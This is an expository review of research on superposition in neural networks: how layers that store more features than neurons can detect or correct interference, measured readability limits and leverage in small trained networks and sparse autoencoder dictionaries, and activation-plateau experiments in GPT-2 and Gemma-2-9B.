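Small trained networks contain parts of these constructions. Adler and Shavit compute most of their ANDs by connecting both inputs to the same neurons, where a bias of −1 leaves a positive value only if both inputs are active. They report that later work found the same arrangement in toy networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Shi and colleagues describe another network, trained by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), that applies a ReLU to each of 100 features using 50 neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, much as in the sparse codes above. But this solution appeared only when the loss penalised large errors more heavily than squared error does. The network had no correction layers, and its outputs were about 19% too small.

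### Can a layer notice that it is overloaded?

Suppose the readouts output a set of features, and a later step subtracts the sum of their directions from the activation. Without any disturbance, the remainder is zero if the set is correct. If the set is wrong, the remainder is the difference between two states, so its length is at least D, the minimum distance between states. A disturbance of length r changes the remainder's length by at most r. So if r is below D/2, checking whether the remainder is longer than D/2 detects every wrong set and raises no false alarms. D must account for every state the readouts can output, including those with more features than are ever active at once.

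Separate readouts with such an alarm can thus detect errors wherever a joint decoder could correct them. In the pentagon, the readouts report feature 2 when features 1 and 3 are active, which leaves a remainder of length 0.38. This is the minimum distance, so an alarm set at half that, 0.19, goes off. In the earlier example of four directions that form two pairs with the same sum, a threshold of 1/2 makes all four readouts fire. The remainder then has length 1.15, so the alarm detects the error even though no decoder could correct it.

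Serious overload is easy to notice. If 64 features are active in the example layer instead of 16, a threshold of 0.6 produces about 134 misfires and three or four misses. Subtracting the reported features from the activation then doubles its length, from about 8 to about 16, instead of cancelling it.

The subtraction requires the values of all F readouts, which is more than a layer of n neurons can hold. It is easier to detect overload from the length of the activation. For random directions this length is close to √s, and in the example layer it varies by only about 2% for a fixed number of active features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* constructs a small network that measures it. The network multiplies the activation by a random matrix and adds up the ReLUs of the resulting values, and this sum is nearly proportional to the activation's length. The paper uses the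 measurement to bring every activation to the same length by adding a multiple of a fixed random vector that hardly affects the features. The same sum could also be used to detect overload, though it would not show which readouts were wrong.

Adler and Shavit build in a more specific detector. Some inputs feed into so many gates that two such inputs active together would cause severe interference. A dedicated gate detects this known combination instead of examining a remainder.

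These are designed networks, so they show that overload detection is possible but not that training produces it. In a trained network, the remainder would also contain anything the known features do not account for, so a large remainder could mean that the list of features is incomplete, even if every readout is correct.

### Decoding by repetition

A network that can calculate the remainder can also use it to correct errors. Suppose each feature has one unit and the units run in rounds. In each round, a unit subtracts from its original score the interference that the features reported in the previous round would cause, then applies its threshold again. With 32 active features in the example layer, a threshold of 0.6 gives about six errors in the first round. In the second round, the subtraction removes the interference from the correctly reported features, so only the six errors still disturb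 the scores. These rarely push a score across the threshold, so the second round normally has no errors.

Repetition fails if later rounds reproduce a mistake in the first report. When features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are active, the first round reports feature 2. Subtracting feature 2's interference lowers the scores of features 1 and 3 from 0.19 to −0.12 and leaves feature 2's score at 0.62, so every later round also reports feature 2. The error can still be detected from the remainder.

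Recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another, can perform such repeated decoding through their own dynamics. *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes* (Chaudhuri and Fiete, 2019) describes a network whose number of stable states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If a fixed fraction of the neurons have the wrong value, the network returns to the right state without a separate decoder. Sparse, nearly random connections keep the states far enough apart, as in some of the best error-correcting codes. These states are codewords designed for error correction, whereas the activations of a layer in superposition are whatever sums its active features produce.

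## Do trained networks and dictionaries have wider margins than random directions?

Random directions have been the main example so far because their overlaps are easy to calculate, but training could produce wider margins. Borobia and colleagues tested this in small networks whose true features are known, and in dictionaries that other groups had extracted from language models. The figures below come from the second version of their paper, which corrects three theorems and withdraws several earlier interpretations of the data.

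### Small networks with known features

Borobia and colleagues trained some networks on squared error and others on the fourth power of the error, and compared both with untrained networks with random weights. They used 400 networks in total, including the untrained ones, with widths from 50 to 400. Each network has one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons and, in the main experiment, 2n inputs, so it handles twice as many features as it has neurons. Each input is non-zero on 1% of examples, with a value between −1 and 1, and the network must output the ReLU of every input. A feature's direction is the list of weights from its input to the n neurons.

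They measured a limit κ for every feature. Some probe and threshold can read the feature correctly in every state with at most s active features if and only if s is less than κ. The smallest κ in a layer therefore gives the number of active features at which the first readout must fail, even with the best possible probe for every feature. κ determines whether a margin exists, but doesn't measure how wide it is.

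| Width n | Fourth-power error | Random directions | Squared error | Fourth-power relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 4.43 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 6.24 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 8.91 | 1.07 | 1.18 |

Training with fourth-power error allows one or two more features to be active at once while all features remain readable. At width 400, every feature is readable with up to ten active, compared with eight for random directions. This gain is small compared with what the best probes achieve without any training. The coherence of 800 random directions in 400 dimensions is about 0.23, which guarantees correct readings for only two active features when each probe is the feature's own direction.

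The relative advantage also shrinks with width. Over these four widths, the smallest κ grows roughly as n^0.41 for the trained networks and as n^0.50 for random directions. The absolute advantage rises from 1.3 to 1.8 active features at width 200, then falls to 1.6 at width 400. If both trends continued, the advantage would vanish near width 3,000, but Borobia and colleagues warn that four widths cannot establish this. Every network had 50,000 training steps, so the widest ones may be undertrained. The growth in κ is at least regular. Before training the networks of width 400, the researchers registered a predicted κ of 10.79 based on the smaller widths.

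Trained networks have a smaller advantage over random directions when the layer has more features per neuron. With four features per neuron, trained networks reach 4.31 and 5.62 at widths 100 and 200, while random directions reach 3.40 and 4.72. The gains are 27% and 19%, compared with 36% and 29% for two features per neuron. An earlier version of the paper claimed that training on examples with more active features improves the limit, but it had compared networks with different numbers of features per neuron. When that number was the same, such training made no difference at width 50 and slightly lowered the limit at width 200.

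### Why squared error leaves some features unreadable

Training on squared error gives a smallest κ of about 1, because the directions have very different lengths. The worst feature can therefore be read only when it is active alone, if at all.

Suppose features 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and feature 3 has the short direction (0.2, 0.2). For any probe, feature 3 alone scores 0.2 times the score of feature 1 plus 0.2 times the score of feature 2. A threshold that rejects feature 1, feature 2 and the empty state is at least as high as their scores, so it also rejects feature 3. If feature 3 had length 1, its direction would be (0.71, 0.71) and its κ would be 1.41. A threshold could then detect it when no other feature is active, but could not be correct in every state with two active features.

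Squared error allows such short directions because it penalizes a few large errors relatively lightly. One error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of size 0.1. With the fourth power, the single error adds a hundred times as much as the others together. A network trained on squared error can therefore reach a low loss by computing half its outputs accurately and the rest poorly. This is consistent with the result at width 50, where the outputs of these networks correctly identify a single active feature only 49% of the time.

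The networks trained on fourth-power error have a higher mean squared error than those trained to minimise it. At width 50, the figures are 0.00119 and 0.00083. Training that makes all the features readable thus makes the networks somewhat less accurate on average.

### Training the directions or only the readout

To find out which part of the training matters, Borobia and colleagues froze random directions in some networks and trained only the output weights. They compared these output weights with the linear readout that has the least cross-talk for the same directions. Cross-talk here means the average squared overlap between a probe and the other features' directions, after scaling each probe to give its own feature a score of 1. At width 200, the results are as follows:

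| What is trained | Smallest κ | Cross-talk relative to the least possible | Training loss relative to the least-cross-talk readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions and readout | 8.06 | 1.02 | 9.7 times lower |
| Readout only | 5.87 | 1.92 | 4.5 times lower |
| Neither | 6.27 | 1.00 | equal |

κ depends only on the directions, so training the readout cannot raise it. The two lower values differ because the directions have different lengths. The other two columns are more informative. On random directions, the trained readout accepts almost twice the necessary cross-talk and still has a much lower loss, so minimising cross-talk is the wrong goal for that task. When the directions can adapt as well, the network achieves a low loss and nearly minimal cross-talk together.

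A network's own outputs can be wrong about features that a linear readout can recover. At width 50, κ allows four active features, but with a threshold of 1/2 the network's outputs are completely correct on only 84% of random states with four active features. The best of three linear readouts with the same threshold is correct on 98.5%.

Such comparisons are sensitive to the threshold, as one of the withdrawn findings shows. The first version reported that a linear readout of the values before the ReLU could handle one more active feature than the network. But the search for a good threshold left out the default one, which lowered the network's measured limit by up to five active features at width 400. After the correction, the readout's advantage is at most a quarter of an active feature, and at width 400 the network is ahead.

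Results for random directions are also sensitive to the threshold. With 65,536 random directions in 256 dimensions, Borobia and colleagues found that the largest number of active features that could be read without error in at least 95% of trials was one at a threshold of 0.4, two at 0.5 and four at 0.6. The earlier Gaussian formula similarly predicts an error on about 5% of states with four active features at a threshold of 0.6.

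### Leverage and cross-talk in released dictionaries

Calculating κ takes one optimisation problem per feature, which is slow for large dictionaries. Borobia and colleagues therefore used a quantity called leverage, which takes seconds to compute for a whole dictionary. If Φ is the matrix whose columns are the directions, the leverage of feature i is

h_i = φ_iᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φ_i

If a probe gives feature i a score of 1, the smallest possible sum of its squared overlaps with the other directions is 1/h_i − 1, where h_i is the feature's leverage. A direction at right angles to all the others has leverage 1 and no cross-talk. Two identical directions at right angles to the rest have leverage 1/2 each, because any probe that gives one a score of 1 also gives the other a score of 1.

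The leverages add up to n, so their average is n/F. Total cross-talk is smallest when they are all equal, and it then matches the minimum in the Welch bound. The cross-talk ratio compares the actual total with this minimum:

R = n/(F(F − n)) · (sum of all 1/h_i − F)

R is therefore at least 1, and it measures how unevenly a dictionary spreads leverage. Borobia and colleagues calculated it for 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from a further language model, after scaling every direction to length 1. All 40 ratios, from 1.0055 to 1.2018, are higher than those of random directions in the same numbers, which lie between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The autoencoder dictionaries come from these models:

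| Language model | Width n | Dictionary size F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1.0178–1.2018 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.0055–1.1849 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.0306–1.1704 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 4,084–65,536 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 36,864 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| SmolLM2-135M, random weights | 576 | 36,864 | 1.0038–1.0065 |

The last row, which is not among the 40, is a control. The research group EleutherAI trained autoencoders with the same method and data on SmolLM2 and on a copy with randomly initialised weights. In all ten layers, the ratio for the random copy is close to 1 and lower than for the trained model. The uneven leverage therefore reflects something the language model learned, not the process of fitting an autoencoder. But Borobia and colleagues know of no other such pair of models.

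Within a model, the ratio depends more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, it falls from 1.20 in layer 17 to 1.02 in layer 30. The Pythia dictionaries all come from one layer, and their ratio hardly changes even though the largest is sixteen times the size of the smallest.

Even the highest ratio raises typical interference only moderately. In a dictionary of that size, the minimum cross-talk corresponds to an overlap of 0.0151, and a ratio of 1.20 raises this to 0.0166. With 50 active features of equal strength, the standard deviation of the interference rises from about 0.107 to 0.117. But the increase is uneven across features. The average leverage in this dictionary is 1/16, and a feature with half that leverage has a total squared cross-talk of 31 instead of 15. Its interference is typically 44% larger, so it needs either a different threshold or fewer active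 features.

### When some feature must become unreadable

Low leverage also limits κ. It means that the other directions can reproduce φ_i with small coefficients, whose squares add up to h_i/(1 − h_i). There are F − 1 coefficients, so their absolute values add up to at most the square root of (F − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i). If the leverage is at most 1/2, no single coefficient is larger than 1 in size. Let C be the sum of the absolute values. Once 1 + C features can be active together, some weighted average of states with feature i equals a weighted average of states without it. No probe can then score every state with the feature higher than every state without it, so κ_i is at most 1 + C. This gives the bound that Borobia and colleagues state for leverage up to 1/2:

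κ_i ≤ 1 + √((F − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i))

The first version omitted the condition on leverage, and the inequality can fail without it.

In any dictionary, at least one feature has leverage at or below the average, n/F. If F is much larger than n, that feature's κ is at most about 1 + √n. So however the features are arranged and whichever probes are used, some feature becomes unreadable once roughly √n features can be active together. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 67. This fits the earlier result that the width must grow almost as the square of s.

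Uneven leverage lowers the limit further. All 40 dictionaries reach guaranteed failure at between 13 and 45 active features, which is 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions. The autoencoders normally use 50 or 64 entries at a time, so every dictionary contains a feature that no linear threshold can read in all states of that size. These failures happen in worst-case states, which may almost never occur.

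The inequality cannot establish that a random code is safe, although Borobia and colleagues describe one as "still safe" where a released dictionary has already failed. For 800 directions in 400 dimensions with equal leverage, the inequality gives an upper limit of about 29, but the smallest κ they measured for random directions was 8.9. The comparison between dictionaries and random directions is therefore between upper limits, and the true limits could differ by more or less.

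### Duplicate and unused directions

Features can be indistinguishable even when the ratio R is 1. In the earlier example of a layer that stores copies of one orthogonal set, two copies give every direction a leverage of 1/2, so R is 1, yet every κ is 1.

Random directions with two features per dimension have nearly the same total cross-talk as the duplicated set, about 1 for each feature. In 400 dimensions, the random directions spread each feature's cross-talk over 799 other features, with a typical overlap of 0.035, whereas the duplicated set puts all of it on a single other feature, with an overlap of 1.

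A guarantee therefore also needs a condition on individual overlaps. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove that readouts made of a ReLU with a suitable bias identify a random set of active features with high probability when the directions cover the space almost evenly and have low coherence. The expected number of active features can then be of order n/log F. The duplicated set covers the space perfectly evenly but does not have low coherence, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

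A different problem is that dictionary entries that never activate on real data still affect the leverage of the other entries. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions has two entries along the first axis and one along the second, which gives R = 1.33. Adding an unused entry doesn't change what the autoencoder computes, but it lowers R to 1 if the entry lies along the second axis and raises R to 1.5 if it lies along the first.

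Borobia and colleagues point out that wide dictionaries are the most likely to contain unused entries, and that removing those entries would require activation data, which their study did not use. The comparison with the randomly initialised model could also be affected if its autoencoders had a different share of unused entries. A dictionary also may not contain the network's own features, because, as Shi and colleagues note, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without identifying the underlying directions.

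### Do the small networks compute in superposition?

Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced the task of computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. Their network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, which would be a stronger result than storing more features than it had dimensions. According to Borobia and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues (2026) argued that this network, trained on squared error, mostly exploited a term in the task that mixes the inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on fourth-power error and obtained the sparse codewords described earlier, with five to seven neurons per feature.

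Leverage varies much more between features in networks trained on squared error than in those trained on fourth-power error. At width 50, it ranges from 0.009 to 0.994 with squared error, as one would expect if some features have a neuron almost to themselves and others have almost nothing. With fourth-power error, it ranges from 0.48 to 0.52, so all features get nearly equal shares.

Borobia and colleagues also found that the decisions of the squared-error networks matched those of a purely linear readout on 99.1% of states, compared with 21.8% for the fourth-power networks. This is weaker evidence because the test features were either on or off, never negative, so even a neuron that correctly computes the ReLU of one input would have had no negative input to set to zero.

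If each of the 100 sparse codewords has six of the 50 neurons, some pair must share at least two. If no pair shared more than one, each neuron could belong to at most nine codewords, since each of those would need five more neurons of its own from the remaining 49. There could then be at most 50 × 9/6 = 75 codewords. For 0/1 codewords, sharing at least two neurons means a cosine of at least 1/3, so with the codewords themselves as probes, thresholds are guaranteed to work for at most two active features. The measured κ of 4.49 allows four, but only with better probes. The trained output weights have cross-talk less than 3% above the minimum for any probes.

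The case for computation in superposition is now fairly good for this task, but it depends on training with fourth-power error, which penalises large errors heavily. Developers do not train language models with this loss, and the result does not show what their usual losses produce.

### Reading codewords from the weights

Codewords can also be visible in the weights alone. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to decide whether any of eight pairs of inputs was complete, meaning that both inputs were on. They kept the neurons with a positive output weight and looked only at the signs of the input weights. The two inputs of a pair had almost the same signs throughout, and the neurons where both were positive formed the pair's codeword. Three of the codewords were these:

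| Pair of inputs | Neurons in the codeword |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

The overlaps leave only a narrow range for a threshold. Suppose each input has weight 1 to the neurons in its codeword and 0 to the others, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two of its inputs are on. The complete pair 9 and 13 produces a total of 4. Inputs 3 and 5, which belong to different pairs, share three neurons and produce 3. An output threshold would have to lie between these totals. But inputs 3, 5 and 9 together produce 6, which exceeds any such threshold even though no pair is complete.

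Negative weights solve much of this problem. If the weights outside the codewords are −1 instead of 0, inputs 3, 5 and 9 produce only 2, while the complete pair still produces 4. The trained network has many such weights. It also has neurons with negative output weights that respond when only one input of a pair is on, and these reduce the output further.

In larger experiments, Adler and colleagues used 32 inputs and formulas with up to 64 groups of four inputs. The network had to detect whether any group was complete. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons, errors began roughly when the number of groups reached the number of neurons. They therefore say that these networks do not really achieve superposition.

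The limit follows from counting positive weights. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of each neuron's 32 input weights are positive, so j neurons provide about 8j positive input weights that codewords can use. Each group uses four of these weights in every neuron of its codeword, so the codewords of k groups can average at most 2j/k neurons. When k equals j, that average is two neurons, and errors began at about this point.

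Adler and colleagues saw no sign that the overlaps themselves caused the failure. But short codewords leave little tolerance for overlap. When two codewords share one neuron, each raises the other's average by 1/6 if they have six neurons each, but by 1/2 if they have two. A group whose codeword is a single neuron can't be distinguished from another group that uses the same neuron.

The biases also changed as the formulas grew. With few groups, nearly all neurons with positive output weights had a negative bias, as a threshold requires. From about 15 to 20 groups, more of them had a positive bias. Adler and colleagues suggest that a negative weight on one of a group's four inputs can partly replace the negative bias. The bias alone may therefore not show where a trained neuron's threshold lies.

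## Do language models absorb errors up to a measurable radius?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so we cannot calculate its margins as we can for a small network. Researchers can instead disturb an activation and check how much of the disturbance reaches the later layers. If those layers correct errors, small disturbances should fade and larger ones should change the output abruptly. Experiments show roughly this pattern. Researchers call the range of disturbance sizes over which the output hardly changes an activation plateau.

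### Plateaus around real activations

In these experiments, the activation is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an early activation of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping its length constant. The model's next-token predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed immediately.

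Simple thresholds would produce a similar plateau. In the earlier example layer, with 1,024 dimensions, sixteen active features and a threshold of 0.6, the activation has a length of about 4. A random rotation leaves the spread of the absent features' scores unchanged, but multiplies the average score of the present features by the cosine of the angle. Rotating by 30 degrees causes about 0.25 misses per input, 40 degrees about 1.4, and 50 degrees about six. Rotating towards one absent feature causes an error at only about 9 degrees, because that feature's score rises to 4 times the sine of the angle, which passes 0.6 there.

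*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports how a model's output changes as an activation moves in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models showed almost no jumps. Hundreds or thousands of gates inside the model switched sign between two dissimilar prompts, so a jump does not correspond to a single neuron's threshold.

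The flattening builds up over many layers, whereas the error-correction layers described earlier would round off an error in one step. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large become flatter and their edges sharper as more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when they held constant the outputs of the MLP blocks, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. Holding constant the attention blocks, which carry information between tokens, had little effect. Each MLP responds weakly to changes near the two original activations and more strongly somewhere between them, and these differences roughly multiply from layer to layer.

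Plateaus alone are weak evidence for error correction in superposition. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, raised this objection in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post. Even without superposition, a model that performs well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, and if it reads information along particular directions, most small random disturbances will hardly affect what it reads. Heimersheim replied that Chan's argument explains why a model should be insensitive but not how it achieves this, and that some form of error correction is still necessary.

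A stronger test is whether the model treats feature directions differently from others. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than in a random direction. But the choice of random directions affects this comparison. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) showed in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that directions which subtract the original activation change the output more, on average, than directions which do not. Heimersheim then wrote in a note added to the earlier post that this might largely explain the difference.

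### Breaking the plateau with two directions

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim) compares single directions with mixtures of two. The same researchers trained the 50-neuron network described earlier. Suppose we rotate the example layer's activation equally towards two absent features. Each feature receives only 1/√2 of the push, so neither score passes 0.6 until about 12 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for a single feature. A model that responded only to the overall size of the push would change its output at the same angle in both cases.

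The main experiment uses Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and works as follows:

1. Take the activation at the last token of a five-token text, after layer 2, and rotate it towards a chosen direction without changing its length.
2. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved. Repeat this for 30 texts and take the median at each angle.
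3. Find the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest response that both directions can reach on their own.
4. Repeat the measurement for mixtures of the two directions, from all of the first to all of the second.

The size of a push is the activation's length times the sine of the rotation angle. At the point where a mixture breaks the plateau, let u be the part of the push along the first direction, divided by the push needed when that direction acts alone. Let v be the same ratio for the second direction. The researchers fit the curve

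u^p + v^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. If only the overall size matters, p is 2 and the curve is a circle, or an ellipse before the rescaling. If each direction has an independent threshold, the plateau ends only when u or v reaches 1, so the curve is a square and p is infinite. Because u and v are ratios, p does not depend on how sensitive the model is to either direction alone.

When p = 2, the response depends on a sum of squares, so a mixture of two equally sensitive perpendicular directions has as much effect as either direction alone. Such a response can single out at most n perpendicular directions, where n is the number of dimensions. The response can therefore favour more than n features over their mixtures only if p is above 2.

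### The measured exponents

The experiment tests three kinds of candidate feature:

- Contrastive directions are differences between average activations for matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There are 33 of them, for 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The researchers kept the 318 pairs with an overlap below 0.1.
- SAE directions are the 33 most active entries in a sparse autoencoder dictionary.
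- MELBO directions come from a search for the directions that change later activations most.

The baselines are random directions, the principal components of real activations (the directions in which they vary most), and average differences between randomly paired activations. The last baseline controls for how the contrastive directions were made, since it differs from them only in lacking a shared concept.

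For two directions of equal sensitivity, p translates into an extra distance. Suppose that each direction alone breaks the plateau at a push of size 1, and an equal mixture breaks it at size r. The mixture pushes r/√2 along each direction, so

2(r/√2)^p = 1, which gives r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the mean exponents.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval for the mean | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
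|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

Fully independent thresholds would require a 41% larger push, so even the contrastive directions show only about a seventh of that increase. If each direction alone broke the plateau at 20 degrees, an equal mixture would break it at about 21.3 degrees, compared with 28.9 degrees for independent thresholds. The interval for MELBO directions extends almost down to 2 and overlaps the intervals of all three baselines.

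The contrastive result is fairly robust. It holds in five other language models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also holds for other layers, texts, measures of response and thresholds, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. The SAE result comes only from Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as a notable exception to their findings, and the later paper does not explain the difference.

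### Rotating away from features, and a network with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated contrastive directions gradually towards random ones, and the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. Random directions had already given about 2, so the end point was expected, but the steady decline suggests that the exponent increases as a direction more closely matches the candidate feature.

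To measure p for true features, the researchers tested a small network that removes noise from inputs with two active features. It has 1,024 neurons and four, eight or sixteen times as many features. Its connections are random, and the researchers adjusted only their density and two overall scale factors. For the true feature directions, p is between 3 and 3.4 and is highest when the network has the most features. When the tested directions have a cosine of only about 0.8 with the true ones, p drops to between 2.3 and 2.6.

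Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue from this that 2.3 is probably a lower bound for the true features of a language model, because their candidate directions match those features only approximately. Their argument is plausible if language models resemble the small network. However, that network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers put little weight on its exact exponents. The experiment shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists. Testing a similar network without error correction would show whether p stays at 2.

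In the 8,192-feature version of the small network, two single features break the plateau at pushes of 4.1 to 4.3, and their equal mixture breaks it at 4.70, about 12% farther out. The formula for the extra push predicts 11%, using the exponent of 2.91 fitted to a pair in this network.

The same formula fails for mixtures of many features. If every feature contributed its own term with that exponent, a perturbation in a random direction would have to go about 3.5 times as far as one along a single feature to reach the break. The measured break is at 5.93, only 1.4 times as far. So p describes mixtures of two features and does not measure how well a network suppresses a disturbance spread over thousands of them.

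### What else could raise the exponent

A response without thresholds can also give an exponent above 2. Suppose that the later layers respond linearly, so that the changes caused by the two directions simply add up. If the cosine between these two changes is ρ, the squared size of the response is proportional to

u² + v² + 2ρuv

When ρ is negative, the changes partly cancel, and an equal mixture needs a push 1/√(1 + ρ) times as large. A cosine of only −0.11 gives the same 6% increase as p = 2.42. The two curves differ by little more than 1% at any mixing angle, which is about the size of the errors in the superellipse fits. The experiment only adds the two directions. Subtracting one of them would distinguish the two explanations, because it reverses the sign of ρ and would make the break come earlier, whereas independent thresholds delay the break either way.

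This effect could also distort the averages. Equal numbers of pairs with cosines of +0.2 and −0.2 would give exponents of roughly 1.6 and 3, with a mean of about 2.3, even though the cosines average to zero. The medians are less sensitive to this distortion, and they are lower than the means in all six rows of the table. They still separate the candidates, at 2.16 to 2.30, from the baselines, at 1.97 to 2.02. The effect could explain that gap only if the candidate features had negative cosines more often than positive ones. There is no obvious reason why they would, but repeating the test in other models does not rule it out, because it uses the same concepts with the same signs.

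One of the two other explanations the paper discusses is that training makes models generally robust, so plateaus have nothing to do with interference between features. The researchers respond that the model would still treat the candidate directions differently from their mixtures. This claim is narrower than the claim that models correct errors, and the evidence supports it better.

The other explanation is that normal activations lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface and later layers bring a disturbed activation back to it. A push along a contrastive direction might then move the activation along the surface, towards the activation for another normal text. A mixture of two such pushes might move it off the surface, and later layers would partly undo the change. The model would then be correcting errors without a separate threshold for each feature.

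*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* describes another mechanism, in which a layer partly corrects the output of the layer just before it. This happens in five of seven major families of open models, on nearly all tokens. The correction is confined to a small subspace, so it is unlikely to protect thousands of features individually, but it could contribute to general robustness.

### Does a high exponent identify a feature?

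If a high p were enough to identify a feature, researchers could find features by searching for directions with the highest p, without labelled texts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this and report that the search finds directions that do not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They have not published the details.

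The evidence for SAE directions is also mixed. *Finding features in transformers* (2026), an earlier report from the same line of work, measured only how soon single directions break the plateau. Contrastive directions broke it much earlier than random ones in three models, but SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. This is compatible with an exponent of 2.28, because p compares directions with their mixtures and does not measure how sensitive the model is to each direction alone. The two studies also selected their SAE directions differently. But if both results held for the same directions, a mixture of two SAE directions would be harder to detect than a random direction, whereas error correction should suppress random directions most.

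*In search of natural features* (2026), by another co-author of *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, looks for error correction differently, by scoring each direction on how much more strongly an MLP block amplifies large components along it than small ones. SAE directions score higher than ordinary activations. But when the author started from more than 100,000 activations of GPT-2 small and repeatedly adjusted each one to raise its score, they all ended up at one of four directions. One corresponds to the word "the" and another to spaces. None is an SAE feature, and the author doubts that most of them are features in the usual sense.

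The author also tried to reproduce the mixture experiment in GPT-2 XL, using pairs of these high- and low-scoring directions. The plateau's edge was clearly not circular, and in places it curved inwards. A superellipse with p above 2 never curves inwards, so the result supports the idea that the model responds differently along some directions, but not the shape found in Gemma. The author describes the work as preliminary and says the principal components of the activations may partly explain the result. Heimersheim co-authored all the earlier plateau studies described here and the 2026 experiment, so a replication by an unconnected group would be especially useful.

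### From a plateau angle to a minimum distance

If a model fully absorbed every disturbance shorter than r around every activation it can produce, activations with different outputs would be at least 2r apart, as with the states of a layer. A plateau-breaking angle can also be converted to a distance. For example, a rotation of 40 degrees moves an activation by 0.68 times its length. But this distance is not a correction radius, so doubling it does not give a minimum distance.

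A correction radius has to hold for the most sensitive activation and the most harmful direction. The 40 degrees apply to random directions, which are relatively harmless, and the 2026 experiment takes the median over 30 texts. MELBO directions are closer to the worst case because MELBO searches for large effects, but it may miss worse ones.

The breaking angle also depends on how large a response counts as a break. The researchers first tried a single threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others passed it almost at once. By one measure of the response, the most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of about 70. The researchers therefore chose a separate threshold for each pair. Separate thresholds work for measuring p, which needs only ratios, but the angles for different pairs then do not belong to one common boundary.

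The plateau also doesn't have to break at the point where a readout starts to fire. In the small denoising network, an active feature has strength 1, but the plateau breaks only when the push along an absent feature exceeds 4, where the network reaches half its largest possible response.

Moving between two real activations comes closer to measuring the distance between states. Janiak and colleagues often found the jump near the middle of the path, where a nearest-codeword decoder would also switch answers. But between similar prompts, the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that some activations have no clear boundary between them. If features can be active at any strength, however weak, the minimum distance over all valid activations is zero, even though many of them lie on plateaus.
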